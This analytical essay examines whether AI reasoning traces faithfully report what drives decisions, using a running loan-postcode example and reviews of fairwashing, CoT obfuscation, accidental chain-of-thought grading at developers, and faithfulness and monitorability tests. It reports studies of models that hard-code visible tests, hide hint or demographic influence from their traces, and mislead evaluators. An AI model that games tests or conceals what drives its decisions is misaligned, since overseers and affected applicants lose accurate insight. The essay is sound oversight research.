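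Research on computer-generated explanations shows more directly how a company could make an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, trained a statistical model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the group they used to test explanations, the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers then searched for a short list of rules that imitated the model but appeared fairer. Their search minimised:

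- (1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × length of the list

Raising β puts more weight on making the rule list look fair and less on matching the model. The selected list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important factor in the original model and the least important in the list. A company could show an auditor the list and claim that it describes the model.

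The researchers also looked for individual explanations for 2,634 women whom the model had placed in the lower income group, and for each woman they found a list of rules that gave the same result and showed no unfairness among similar people. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues reported in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations could also work for new cases and other models, which makes them hard to detect.

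These experiments show that a company could do this, but not that any company has. They also used simpler models than the ones that write reasoning traces. But a developer that tries several summaries and keeps the one its lawyers like best is doing an informal version of the same search.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the incentive to explain a decision accurately depends on the relationship between the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it. A bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use its explanation against it, so it has no incentive to reveal how its system works. Using a standard credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, the researchers found more than 100 different changes per person that would have reversed the decision. A bank could therefore pick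 a true explanation that suited it and leave out an awkward one.

A trace gives the bank less freedom because the model writes it before the decision, so the bank cannot search for a better one afterwards without replacing the original. The bank regains some of that freedom if it can write its own summary of the trace. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with access to the system should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly.

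### Reasons to keep traces accurate

Bordt and colleagues contrast the bank with a company that makes software for diagnosing skin cancer and works closely with the doctors who use it. The company and the doctors both want the explanations to be useful. Bordt and colleagues also argue that a supplier has more reason to explain its decisions correctly if it expects to deal with the same people for a long time, because a false explanation could make them stop trusting it. The company behind the software that missed the tumour has to keep selling to hospitals, while a bank may never deal with a refused applicant again.

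A developer's concern for its reputation encourages accuracy only when someone is likely to discover a false explanation. It can also discourage accuracy, since an accurate trace that contains an offensive remark may embarrass a company more than an inoffensive trace that leaves something out.

Engineers have a more dependable reason to want accurate traces, because they use traces to find faults. According to Korbak and colleagues, traces have revealed software bugs that spoiled tests, models exploiting flaws in their training, and models detecting that they were being tested. A developer that trained its models to produce good-looking traces could lose these warnings and ship a worse product.

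The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommended in a January 2026 brief that developers generally avoid training traces to "look nice". It also declined to recommend publishing raw traces, because doing so could pressure developers to sanitise them. This argument is convenient for its members, who have other reasons to keep their traces private. But Korbak and colleagues, who include university and government researchers as well as developers' employees, raised the same concern.

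A developer can satisfy both its engineers and its lawyers by leaving the raw trace alone and improving the look of the summary only. This would preserve the raw trace as evidence for a court that could obtain it, but it wouldn't help an applicant or a doctor who sees only the summary. It would also give the company another reason to resist disclosing the original.

Trace credit might also help preserve readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that more training on final answers alone could make traces drift from ordinary language, and developers may find it more efficient to use designs that need no written reasoning. In the untested version of the example, a developer earns €2.5 million by keeping and polishing its traces, so it would switch to an unreadable design only if the switch were worth more than that.

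Legal credit for keeping traces could be worthwhile even if the traces were incomplete. Most traces in Young's hint tests acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer, and investigators would have had much less evidence from a model that wrote no trace. A refused applicant might still find her postcode mentioned in a trace if polishing only tidied the grammar, but if polishing taught the model to leave out anything awkward, the credit would reward developers for keeping a text that no longer helped her.

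## What happens when training rewards the text of the reasoning

To earn trace credit through training, a developer must turn a legal standard into a score that a program can calculate millions of times. The effect on the traces depends on what the score measures. Researchers have rewarded models for winning people's approval, writing readable text, getting answers right, and naming factors that changed a decision. The results differ so much that a law that simply encouraged or banned training on traces would be too blunt.

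### Rewards for readable or convincing text

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied an older, widely used method that rewards a model when people approve of its output. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After training, people approved of more outputs, but the models were no more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

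A judge who reads a trace and cannot test it is in much the same position as those evaluators. Their approval rewarded whatever convinced them, and a convincing defence of a wrong answer was sometimes easier for the model to produce than a right answer. The comparison is imperfect because these models were arguing for their answers rather than writing modern reasoning traces, and a court would take longer than ten minutes.

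A narrower reward is less likely to have this effect. When training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the intended language, because an earlier model had mixed languages. The traces stayed in one language, but performance fell slightly. If training on final answers alone makes traces drift from ordinary language, as Korbak and colleagues warn, developers may need some reward like this to keep them readable.

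DeepSeek's reward did not depend on what the words meant. A trace in consistent English that attributed the decision to the loan applicant's debts would earn the full reward whether or not her postcode had decided the outcome. The reward also gave the model no obvious reason to leave the postcode out. It probably had little effect on faithfulness, although the company did not test this.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for writing solutions that the verifier accepted. The solutions had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and incorrect when it was in its "sneaky" role.

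As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore made explanations of right answers clearer and explanations of wrong answers more misleading. The prover also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss called the "legibility tax", but its solutions were easier to check.

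The researchers could check that the helpful role gave correct solutions because school mathematics problems have known answers. Loan decisions have no such answers, so a developer that rewarded its loan model for explanations that a verifier accepted would have no simple way to make sure it was training the helpful role.

Developers can also penalise undesirable statements in traces, but this can remove the statements without removing the behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues, who cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues. This is the most worrying result for trace credit, because a company whose lawyers fear damaging traces would naturally think of such a penalty first.

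### Rewards for the answer alone

Grading only the model's answers may not avoid this problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on training with penalties, found that a penalty on the answer can also change the trace. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated in a certain way to complete a task, the trace stopped mentioning it too. This happened even when the penalised property was relevant to completing the task.

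*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this "feedback spillover" can occur. First, a trace that discusses cheating is more likely to lead to an answer that mentions cheating, so penalizing such answers also makes such traces rarer. Second, as Korbak and colleagues also describe, a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may avoid it in its traces too, because some of the same parts of the model produce both.

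Suppose a bank asks its supplier for a model that never mentions postcodes in refusal letters. During training, the supplier grades only the letters, not the reasoning traces. The traces might stop mentioning postcodes anyway, and the supplier could truthfully say it had never graded them.

Training that rewards only the final answer can also make a trace less informative, even if nobody penalises particular statements in it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a paper from May 2026, tracked several small models during such training. One of them, a Google Gemma model, received arithmetic problems with a professor's guess at the answer, which was right three quarters of the time. The model increasingly followed the guess, even when it was wrong, but its traces seldom mentioned the guessed value.

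In a second task, two larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. They increasingly wrote programs that just listed the expected results. In the main experiment, nearly all the visible tests passed by the end, but only about 32% of the hidden ones did. The traces almost never revealed the shortcut.

The third test is the most relevant to ordinary products. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems without hints, and added wrong hints only when they tested it. As training progressed, the model became less likely to acknowledge a hint in its trace when it had followed one. Because the training included no hints, the decline seems to have been a side effect of learning to get answers right.

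Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mention hints more often than other models, but they compared different models, while *Faithfulness as Information Flow* followed the same model over time. The two findings could both hold if training a model to reason makes its traces more open at first, and further training on answers then reverses some of the gain. The May 2026 experiments used models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, so the size of any such effect in the commercial models is uncertain.

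### Traces that rewards reached by accident

Some developers have trained on traces by mistake despite a policy against it. In a December 2025 changelog entry in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and technical problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

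Reward code with access to a trace may not use it. In some cases, though, the code included preference models, which score text by how much people would like it. Anthropic said this would have put some training pressure on the traces, but it did not know whether the effect was significant. It also found that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its trace. That is good evidence that the model was not storing hidden meanings in the trace's exact wording, but the test cannot detect reasoning that the trace omits, because the paraphrase would omit it too.

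Estimates of the share of training episodes affected changed in August. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes new figures ranging from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. For two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the share was 2.7%. Anthropic also said it had found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the company thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's traces substantially less monitorable on one test, but it saw no evidence that they had become less faithful.

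OpenAI made a similar disclosure in 2026, after it built a system to detect such errors and applied it to past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence. The grader that could see traces had scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the measure unaffected.

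The reviewer mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely. But training runs are so large that even a weak influence could add up. The review supposes that a run used ten trillion tokens, and that seeing the trace changed the grader's score 1% of the time. The affected part of the training would then be:

- 10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

That may be more than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. OpenAI also reported experiments in which larger numbers of graded attempts left various features of traces unchanged. The reviewer found these experiments convincing for the features tested, such as how confident a trace sounds, but thought that rare statements about a model's goals might disappear faster. Rare remarks about postcodes might also disappear faster.

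These incidents are evidence about how well a company can control what its training rewards, though they did not involve legal rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier exposures at Anthropic. One affected less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6. The other affected Claude Opus 4 and seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training.

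Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger error. A sample of that size has a more than 99.9% chance of including an affected episode if the error affects 8% of episodes, but only about a 1% chance if it affects 0.01%. A better test for rare errors would be to change only the trace and check whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to set up, which is little work for a company that trains leading models.

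### The industry norm and its exceptions

These accidents violated the industry norm against training traces to "look nice". The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) states this norm as a preference, all else equal, and advises developers to avoid training the trace, where appropriate, for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions. It also suggests that a developer might turn down a small gain in capability that would make the trace much less readable.

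The brief allows exceptions, including process supervision, which rewards the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. The Frontier Model Forum says future research may show this to be the right approach even if it reduces monitorability. Korbak and colleagues likewise accept that a large improvement in a model's conduct might justify a small loss of monitorability. They also suggest that a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training.

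As worded, the norm also seems to discourage rewarding traces for accuracy. A developer that rewarded traces for reporting the postcode's influence would be training them for a purpose other than better outputs. But the norm is meant to keep the text authentic, and that aim supports such a reward only if it makes traces more accurate rather than just teaching the model to pass a test.

Relying on the norm too much is also risky, because a developer could follow it perfectly and still end up with traces that omit a lot. The Redwood Research review says that spillover from training on outputs may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It adds that new models sometimes learn from text written by older ones and could inherit their faults. In Redwood Research's post about Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt makes an informed guess, rather than a measurement, that Anthropic's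 models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is largely because training on the output has affected the traces, with the accidents playing a smaller part.

### Rewards for tested faithfulness

Researchers have also tried to reward explanations for being accurate. In 2024, Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistencies during training, which Barez and colleagues describe as only partly successful. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that did not reflect what had caused the answer. Newer methods use the model's own behaviour as the standard, because there is no outside answer key for what influenced a particular model.

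Hase and Potts published one such method, counterfactual simulation training, in 2026. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes it as rewarding traces that help a second model, the simulator, predict how the first model would respond to changed inputs. In the loan example, the simulator would read the trace about debts and predict that an applicant with the same finances but a different postcode would also be refused. The model would approve that loan, so the trace would earn a low reward. A trace that mentioned the postcode would earn a higher one. But the method would penalise a trace for hiding a factor, such as the postcode, only if the developer thought to vary that factor.

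Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used a simpler reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026). They inserted a word or an opinion into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed the decision, and for leaving it out if it had not. In one example, a question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer about Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit, a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

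Penalising false mentions is important because a model could get a perfect score on an ordinary hint test by mentioning every hint. Only half the cases in this study had an insertion that mattered, so a model that always mentioned it would have earned half the possible reward.

The researchers measured success by the correlation between influence and mention, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. Suppose a developer tests 100 loan refusals, and the postcode mattered in 50. If the explanations mention it in 40 of those and in 10 of the others, the correlation is:

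- (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

Training on inserted words raised the score from near zero to 0.536 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and to 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. For inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief about the answer, Cheah and colleagues report 0.664 and 0.607. They report the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be wrong.

That other method only taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, but when asked to explain a decision, they often replied that the inserted word had made no difference. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model can detect what influences it, even though the model's explanations still leave those influences out.

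The gains carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on inserted words scored only 0.178 on opinions, and Qwen showed no such transfer. In a legal setting, a model trained to disclose the influence of postcodes might do so for applications from different banks but still not disclose the influence of religion.

Some of the measured improvement may not come from better explanations, as Cheah and colleagues acknowledge. They recorded which insertions mattered to each model before training and used those labels throughout. If training also changed the models' decisions to fit the labels, the score would rise without the explanations becoming more accurate. They trained the models to improve explanations written after a decision, so the method may work differently on reasoning traces.

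*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes how the model learns from each attempt, rather than the reward, to encourage answers that depend on the trace. In the most successful version, only the calculations at the trace's words directly affect the updates to the model's weights. This version improved on ordinary training in this respect and matched its accuracy on the mathematics problems without hints.

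When the researchers later added wrong hints, both versions followed them about equally often, but their traces differed. With the new method, about 90% of the traces in these cases reflected the hint implicitly, and the rate of explicit acknowledgment held steady instead of falling. This is better evidence of transfer than the July results because the training included no hints. But an implicit mention is weak evidence of disclosure, since in the arithmetic experiment it meant only that the hinted number appeared in the trace.

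The method also did not stop the models from using the hints. A lender's model trained this way might still penalise some postcodes but show this more often in its reasoning. That would help applicants challenge decisions, but it would help the lender only if the legal reward for disclosure outweighed the penalty for discrimination.

### How far the experiments fit legal rewards

| Legal reward | Closest experiment | Where the comparison is weak |
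|---|---|---|
| Credit for a readable trace | DeepSeek-R1's reward for using one language | A program can count words in a language, but "intelligible" calls for judgement |
| Credit for a trace that satisfies a judge or certifier | Wen and colleagues' training on people's approval | Courts have more time, and opposing lawyers can challenge the trace |
| Liability when a trace reveals an improper factor | Penalties for undesirable statements | A lender can also remove the factor from its applications |
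| Liability for harmful decisions, with no credit for traces | Training on answers alone | The experiments often rewarded models for using hints, while a discrimination claim punishes the use of postcodes |
| Credit for passing a counterfactual test | Cheah and colleagues' reward for accurate mentions | The researchers chose which factor to test, and used small models and post-hoc explanations |

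The comparison with approval training matters most for the vaguer proposals, such as a damages discount based on explainability. Courts decide too few cases, too late, for a developer to train on their rulings. The developer would have to use a substitute, perhaps a second model that scores each trace as a court might. With no opposing lawyer and no rerun application to consult, that model would be more like the evaluators with ten minutes than like a real court. It would also score millions of traces, so training would exploit any weakness in its scoring far more thoroughly than a few litigants could.

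Even without trace credit, developers would still train on answers, and in the May 2026 experiments this alone made the use of hints less visible. A fair test of trace credit would therefore compare it with ordinary training rather than with a model that had not been optimised at all. DeepSeek's language reward might do well in that comparison, since it kept traces readable with only a slight loss of performance, but a penalty for awkward statements would probably do badly.

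The experiments also cover only training, so these results would not apply to a developer that earned its credit by rewriting the displayed summary or by choosing the model version with the most presentable traces.

Real laws also combine standards that the experiments tested separately. A developer training a model to meet the GDPR's standard, for example, would need to reward both accuracy and readability. These aims may be partly compatible, because Cheah and colleagues found that explanations became shorter as the models learned to mention only what mattered. But the researchers worry that shorter explanations leave out context people need for oversight. A refused applicant might receive a correct sentence about her postcode but too little else to judge the rest of the decision.

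## Technical tests that could show whether a trace is faithful

The earlier calculation about trace credit assumed a test that caught 70% of unfaithful traces and wrongly failed 10% of faithful ones. Researchers rarely have figures like these for real tests, because they seldom know for certain which traces are faithful. They have five main kinds of test, and each checks only some of the four conditions that Barez and colleagues set out. None checks soundness, which a reader can judge from the text alone.

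| Test | Access it needs | Condition it mainly checks | How it can wrongly fail a trace | How it can wrongly pass one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one input | Reruns of the model, and the original traces | Completeness | The decision flipped by chance, or the edit changed something else too | Nobody thought to change the factor that mattered |
| Add a hint | Reruns and traces | Completeness and causal dependence | The trace omits the hint but is otherwise accurate | The trace mentions the hint only in passing |
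| Edit or remove steps | The raw trace, and a way to make the model answer from an altered one | Causal relevance | The model has a second route to the same answer | The altered text confuses the model, so an idle step seems to matter |
| Predict altered cases from the trace | Traces, reruns and a reader | Completeness | The reader misunderstands the trace | The reader guesses from the decision alone |
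| Compare with internal activity | The model's weights | Causal relevance and dependence | The tools miss the activity behind a stated step | The tools find matching activity that has no effect on the answer |

### Changing one input

The tester takes a real loan application, changes one detail and runs both versions. If the decision changes, the tester checks whether that detail appears in the trace as a reason. A lender can do this through a commercial model's ordinary interface, but if the developer withholds the raw trace, the lender can check only the summary.

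Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues used this test in the loan study described earlier. They had a language model suggest factors that might matter and write paired applications, then counted how many decisions flipped in each direction. If b applicants win approval only with the first version and c only with the second, the usual statistic, from McNemar's test, is:

- (b − c)² / (b + c)

If changing a factor flips 70 decisions one way and 30 the other, McNemar's test statistic is 16, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. When many factors are tested, some will pass by chance, so the researchers divided the 5% by the number of factors they had tried. In the cases where changing religion flipped Claude Sonnet 4's decision, the traces cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

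The researchers also checked the test by instructing a Google model to favour or disfavour certain factors, secretly in 40 trials and openly in another 40. The test found 34 of the secret biases and correctly flagged none of the open ones. In the six it missed, the program that looked for disclosures had misclassified ordinary financial language as an admission. This is unusually good evidence about a test's error rates, although an instructed bias may be easier to find than one learned in training.

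Edits can change more than the tester intended. For example, a new postcode might no longer fit the applicant's rent or the distance to her job. A quality check in the loan study removed 42% of the candidate factors, mostly to avoid such problems, and some flawed edits probably still got through. The test also misses any factor that nobody suggests.

Rerunning the application is a better way to find out whether the postcode mattered than asking the model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that models are bad at working out what they would have decided without knowing someone's race or gender. Telling them to ignore the information did not remove the bias and sometimes made it worse. Decisions became fairer when a model could consult a copy of itself that had not seen the information.

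Reading the traces cannot replace technical tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) examined hiring decisions by three models that favoured some demographic groups. Even when changing a candidate's apparent race or gender changed the decision, the researchers found no stated reasoning that acknowledged this influence.

### The postcode test on 1,000 refusals

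Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bank reruns 1,000 refused applications with only the postcode changed, and the model approves 120. Of the 120 original traces, 30 mention the postcode:

- disclosure rate = 30 / 120 = 25%

With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 33%. The bank could not honestly claim that its traces disclose the postcode's influence even half the time.

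Models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the bank also resubmits the 1,000 applications unchanged. The model approves 20. Up to 20 of the 120 approvals, or a sixth, may therefore be due to chance, which leaves at least 100 that are due to the new postcode. (The 20 is itself an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 31.)

Nobody knows which flips were due to chance, so the disclosure rate is uncertain. If none of the 30 traces that mention the postcode belongs to a chance flip, the rate among the 100 flips not due to chance is 30%. If 20 of those traces do, the rate is 10%. Either way, the postcode decided at least 70 cases in which the trace did not mention it.

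The bank should also count how many traces mention the postcode among the 880 applicants whom the model refused again. If 220 do, the rate is 25%, the same as among applicants whose result flipped, so a mention is no evidence that the postcode mattered. If only 20 do, a mention is informative, because 30 of the 50 traces that mention the postcode belong to applicants whose result flipped. But the result also flipped for 90 of the 950 applicants whose traces don't mention it, or 9.5%, compared with 12% of all 1,000 applicants. A trace that doesn't mention the postcode would therefore be almost no reassurance that it didn't matter.

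This is strong evidence that the system uses postcodes, or something closely tied to them, and that its traces usually omit this. The use may still be lawful, since a lender might have a legitimate reason to consider where a mortgaged house stands. The bank tested only refusals, so it can't tell which neighbourhoods gain overall. It would also have to rerun the approved applications, because some of those applicants might be refused if their postcodes were changed.

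The result proves less about any one applicant. If she is among the 120, and nothing else is known about her case, the chance that her postcode made the difference is at least five in six. To learn more, the bank could run her application 100 times with each postcode. If the model refused it 98 times with her own postcode and twice with the other, her postcode almost certainly caused the refusal. If it refused 60 times and 40 times, her postcode worsened her odds, but nobody could tell whether it caused the refusal she received.

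If she is among the 880, her postcode may still have counted against her. The model might refuse anyone with either high debts or a disfavoured address. It would still refuse an applicant with both if only one were changed, so testing one detail at a time would make it look as if neither mattered.

### Adding a hint

A hint test needs the same access as the postcode test. A bank could take applications that the model normally approves, add a colleague's note recommending refusal, and check whether the traces behind any new refusals cite the note. The tester knows exactly what changed and can choose a hint strong enough to flip many decisions.

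According to Barez and colleagues, a low disclosure rate is evidence of unfaithful traces, but a high rate does not show that the other steps in the trace affected the answer or that the trace names every important factor. A model might reliably disclose the influence of colleagues' notes but never that of postcodes. Zaman and Srivastava argue that it is also a mistake to treat a trace as false because it is incomplete.

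The result also depends on how the tester decides what counts as disclosure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took the 10,276 traces from the hint study described earlier and scored them in three ways:

- a search for 38 patterns of words counted 74.4% as faithful
- the same search, with a panel of three AI models voting on any trace that it did not match, counted 82.6%
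- Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%

The methods differed most when the hint was a professor's opinion. The search with the panel passed 97.3% of those traces, and Claude passed 53.9%. In a typical disputed trace, the model wrote that the professor had suggested B, then that its own careful analysis also led to B. The word search counted this as disclosure, but Claude did not, because the trace presented the professor's view as incidental. The stricter reading seems better for a refused applicant, because the model had switched to the hinted answer each time, which makes its claim to have reached that answer independently doubtful.

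The choice of method also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. If a certifier gave credit to the top three models, only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale would qualify under both methods.

Young had no human judgments to compare with these scores, so the study does not establish which method is right. Young recommends using at least two methods and reporting the range. Cost is no obstacle, since Claude scored all 10,276 traces for $48.99. A legal standard would also have to define what counts as disclosure.

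### Editing or removing steps

The tester can also alter the trace and have the model answer again. This tests causal relevance, as in the earlier example of changing a trace to call the applicant's debt-to-income ratio comfortable. But it cannot reveal the postcode's influence if the trace never mentions the postcode, because there is no step to alter. Customers can run the test only if they can see the raw trace.

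A model may have several ways to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step saying that 12 × 12 is 144. The deleted step might have described a method the model really used, with the model using another once the step was gone. Editing a trace can also produce text unlike anything the model would write, and its answer may then change only because the text is strange.

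Different versions of this test can give different results. Zaman and Srivastava found that traces from Gemma 3 4B looked more faithful when the researchers replaced the whole trace with dots than when they made the model unlearn single steps. The opposite was true for two Llama models.

A common and more precise version measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift when the model cannot use its trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls this measure KL-Nec. For each possible answer, let p be its probability with the trace and r its probability without it:

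- KL-Nec = sum of p × ln(p / r) over all possible answers

Suppose the loan model has a 95% probability of refusing when it can use its trace. KL-Nec is about 0.33 if that probability falls to 60% without the trace, and about 0.02 if it falls only to 90%. A higher KL-Nec is supposed to mean that the model relies more on its trace.

When a hint had changed a model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, according to four AI judges. KL-Nec ranked the two models in the opposite order. One possible reason is that a model can sometimes reach the same answer without its trace, so removing even an accurate trace has little effect.

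The comparison covers only two models, and the researchers used a hint test to judge which was "more faithful", so the conflict between the two tests does not prove which one is wrong. But a regulator that relied on KL-Nec alone would have given the better mark to the model that disclosed less, and the researchers advise against using the measure that way.

### Predicting decisions from the trace

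The prediction test, described earlier as a training reward, can also measure how faithful existing traces are. A person or another model reads the trace and predicts how the original model would decide a slightly different case. The tester then runs the original model on that case and compares its decision with the prediction.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared a language model that read the trace with one that saw only the original answer. The difference in how well they predicted the answers shows how much the trace contributes. When Hase and Potts trained models to write more helpful traces, the comparison showed that on two of four sets of questions about general changes to a case, predictions improved mainly because the models' answers had become easier to guess, with little help from the traces.

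Even a useless trace can seem to support accurate predictions. In the postcode example, a reader who always predicted another refusal would be right in 880 of 1,000 cases without reading the trace.

OpenAI's monitorability metric avoids this problem. In its simplest form, it multiplies two shares:

- score = share of the relevant cases that the monitor flags × share of the other cases that it leaves unflagged

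The reader who always predicts refusal flags none of the 120 relevant cases and scores 0. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and a perfect monitor scores 1. Guan, Wang and colleagues chose this formula in *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) because scores such as accuracy change with how common the behaviour is, which makes comparisons between models misleading.

The formula needs an adjustment when chance also affects decisions, because nobody can say which refusals the postcode caused. Guan and colleagues instead estimate the smallest share it must have caused. Suppose the model refuses one application 90 times out of 100 with the applicant's own postcode, and 30 times out of 100 with another:

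- minimum share due to the postcode = (90 − 30) / 90 = 67%

A monitor that flags 30 of the 90 refusal traces (33%) reaches half the minimum and scores 0.5 for the first part. The metric multiplies that score by the square root of the product of two other shares, which measure how well the monitor avoids false alarms with each postcode. If both shares are 90%, the final score is 0.45. A monitor that flagged 60 of the 90 would get full marks for the first part, even if some of the 60 were the wrong ones.

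Guan and colleagues say that their metric does not require a trace to be faithful, so a high score does not show that it is. Their example is an accurate answer in French, which is useless to a monitor that cannot read French. In the loan case, a monitor might infer that the postcode mattered because the trace describes the same debts more harshly for applicants from one district. The model would then be monitorable even though its traces never named the postcode. The monitor also has a specific factor to look for, whereas a refused applicant may not suspect her postcode.

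OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations, some using realistic material such as medical records to which the researchers had added the patient's own diagnosis. Monitors that read traces did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. But scores were very low on a task that asked monitors to detect when a model was agreeing with users to please them. A bank could face the same difficulty in checking whether its model defers to a loan officer's opinion.

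Asking the model follow-up questions about its decision helped the monitor, but less so when the monitor saw only the answers and not the trace that the model wrote before giving them. An examiner could therefore question a bank's model after a refusal, though many banks could provide only the model's answers.

### Comparing the trace with internal activity

A tester with access to the model's weights can look for the postcode's influence directly. In activation patching, the tester runs the application with each postcode, records the activity inside the model, and copies part of that activity from the approved run into the refused one. If the model now approves the loan, that part carried the influence, and the tester can check whether the trace mentions the postcode.

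Only the developer, or someone running an open-weight model, can do this. Barez and colleagues consider it the only way to find a hidden shortcut when the trace is coherent and consistent. But copying activity can disturb more than the tester intended, and the most detailed methods are hard to use on large models. Simpler methods may show only a correlation. For example, a small program trained to recognise postcodes in the model's activity could show that the model represents them, but not that they affect its decisions.

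*Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses a broader measure, which compares the answer's total sensitivity to the words of the prompt with its total sensitivity to the words of the trace. Unlike KL-Nec, this measure ranked the two models in the same order as the AI judges did. It can still miss the influence of a postcode that leads the model to describe the debts more harshly, because the answer then depends heavily on the trace even though the trace never mentions the postcode.

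### Choosing between tests that disagree

Running all five tests would not always settle whether a trace is faithful, because sound tests can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that for any two of three standard measures, there is a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite order. The paper covers explanations that select or score a model's inputs, which are simpler than reasoning traces, and applies its analysis to American credit notices.

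In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would assign 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

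The splitting method measures how much each factor contributed to the result, while changing one factor at a time shows what the applicant could do to change it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that choosing between the methods needs a legal justification as well as a technical one. Regulation B does not specify which method lenders should use, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its two circulars on AI and credit notices in 2025.

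### Once developers know the test

A developer that earns money by passing a test will prepare its models for that test. Even a team that doesn't want to cheat will track the score and release the version that scores best. Hase and Potts' experiments show how much such preparation can achieve. When a trace did not reveal a hint's influence, they had the model rewrite the trace to disclose that influence, then trained the model on the new version. On one set of questions, the share of influenced answers that the reader identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

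This would be a real improvement if it extended beyond the hints used in training, and it partly did. Qwen3-235B's score on six kinds of hint kept out of training doubled from 35% to 70%. (This score is the square root of OpenAI's metric.) Another model improved on sets of questions it had not trained on.

In a separate experiment, the score for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%, but the score for hints against an answer, such as a label marking it as incorrect, rose only from 53% to 57%. A postcode that counts against an applicant may be more like a hint against an answer, so a model could do well on the published test and still leave the postcode out of its trace. The researchers also saw no transfer between hints and more general changes to a question.

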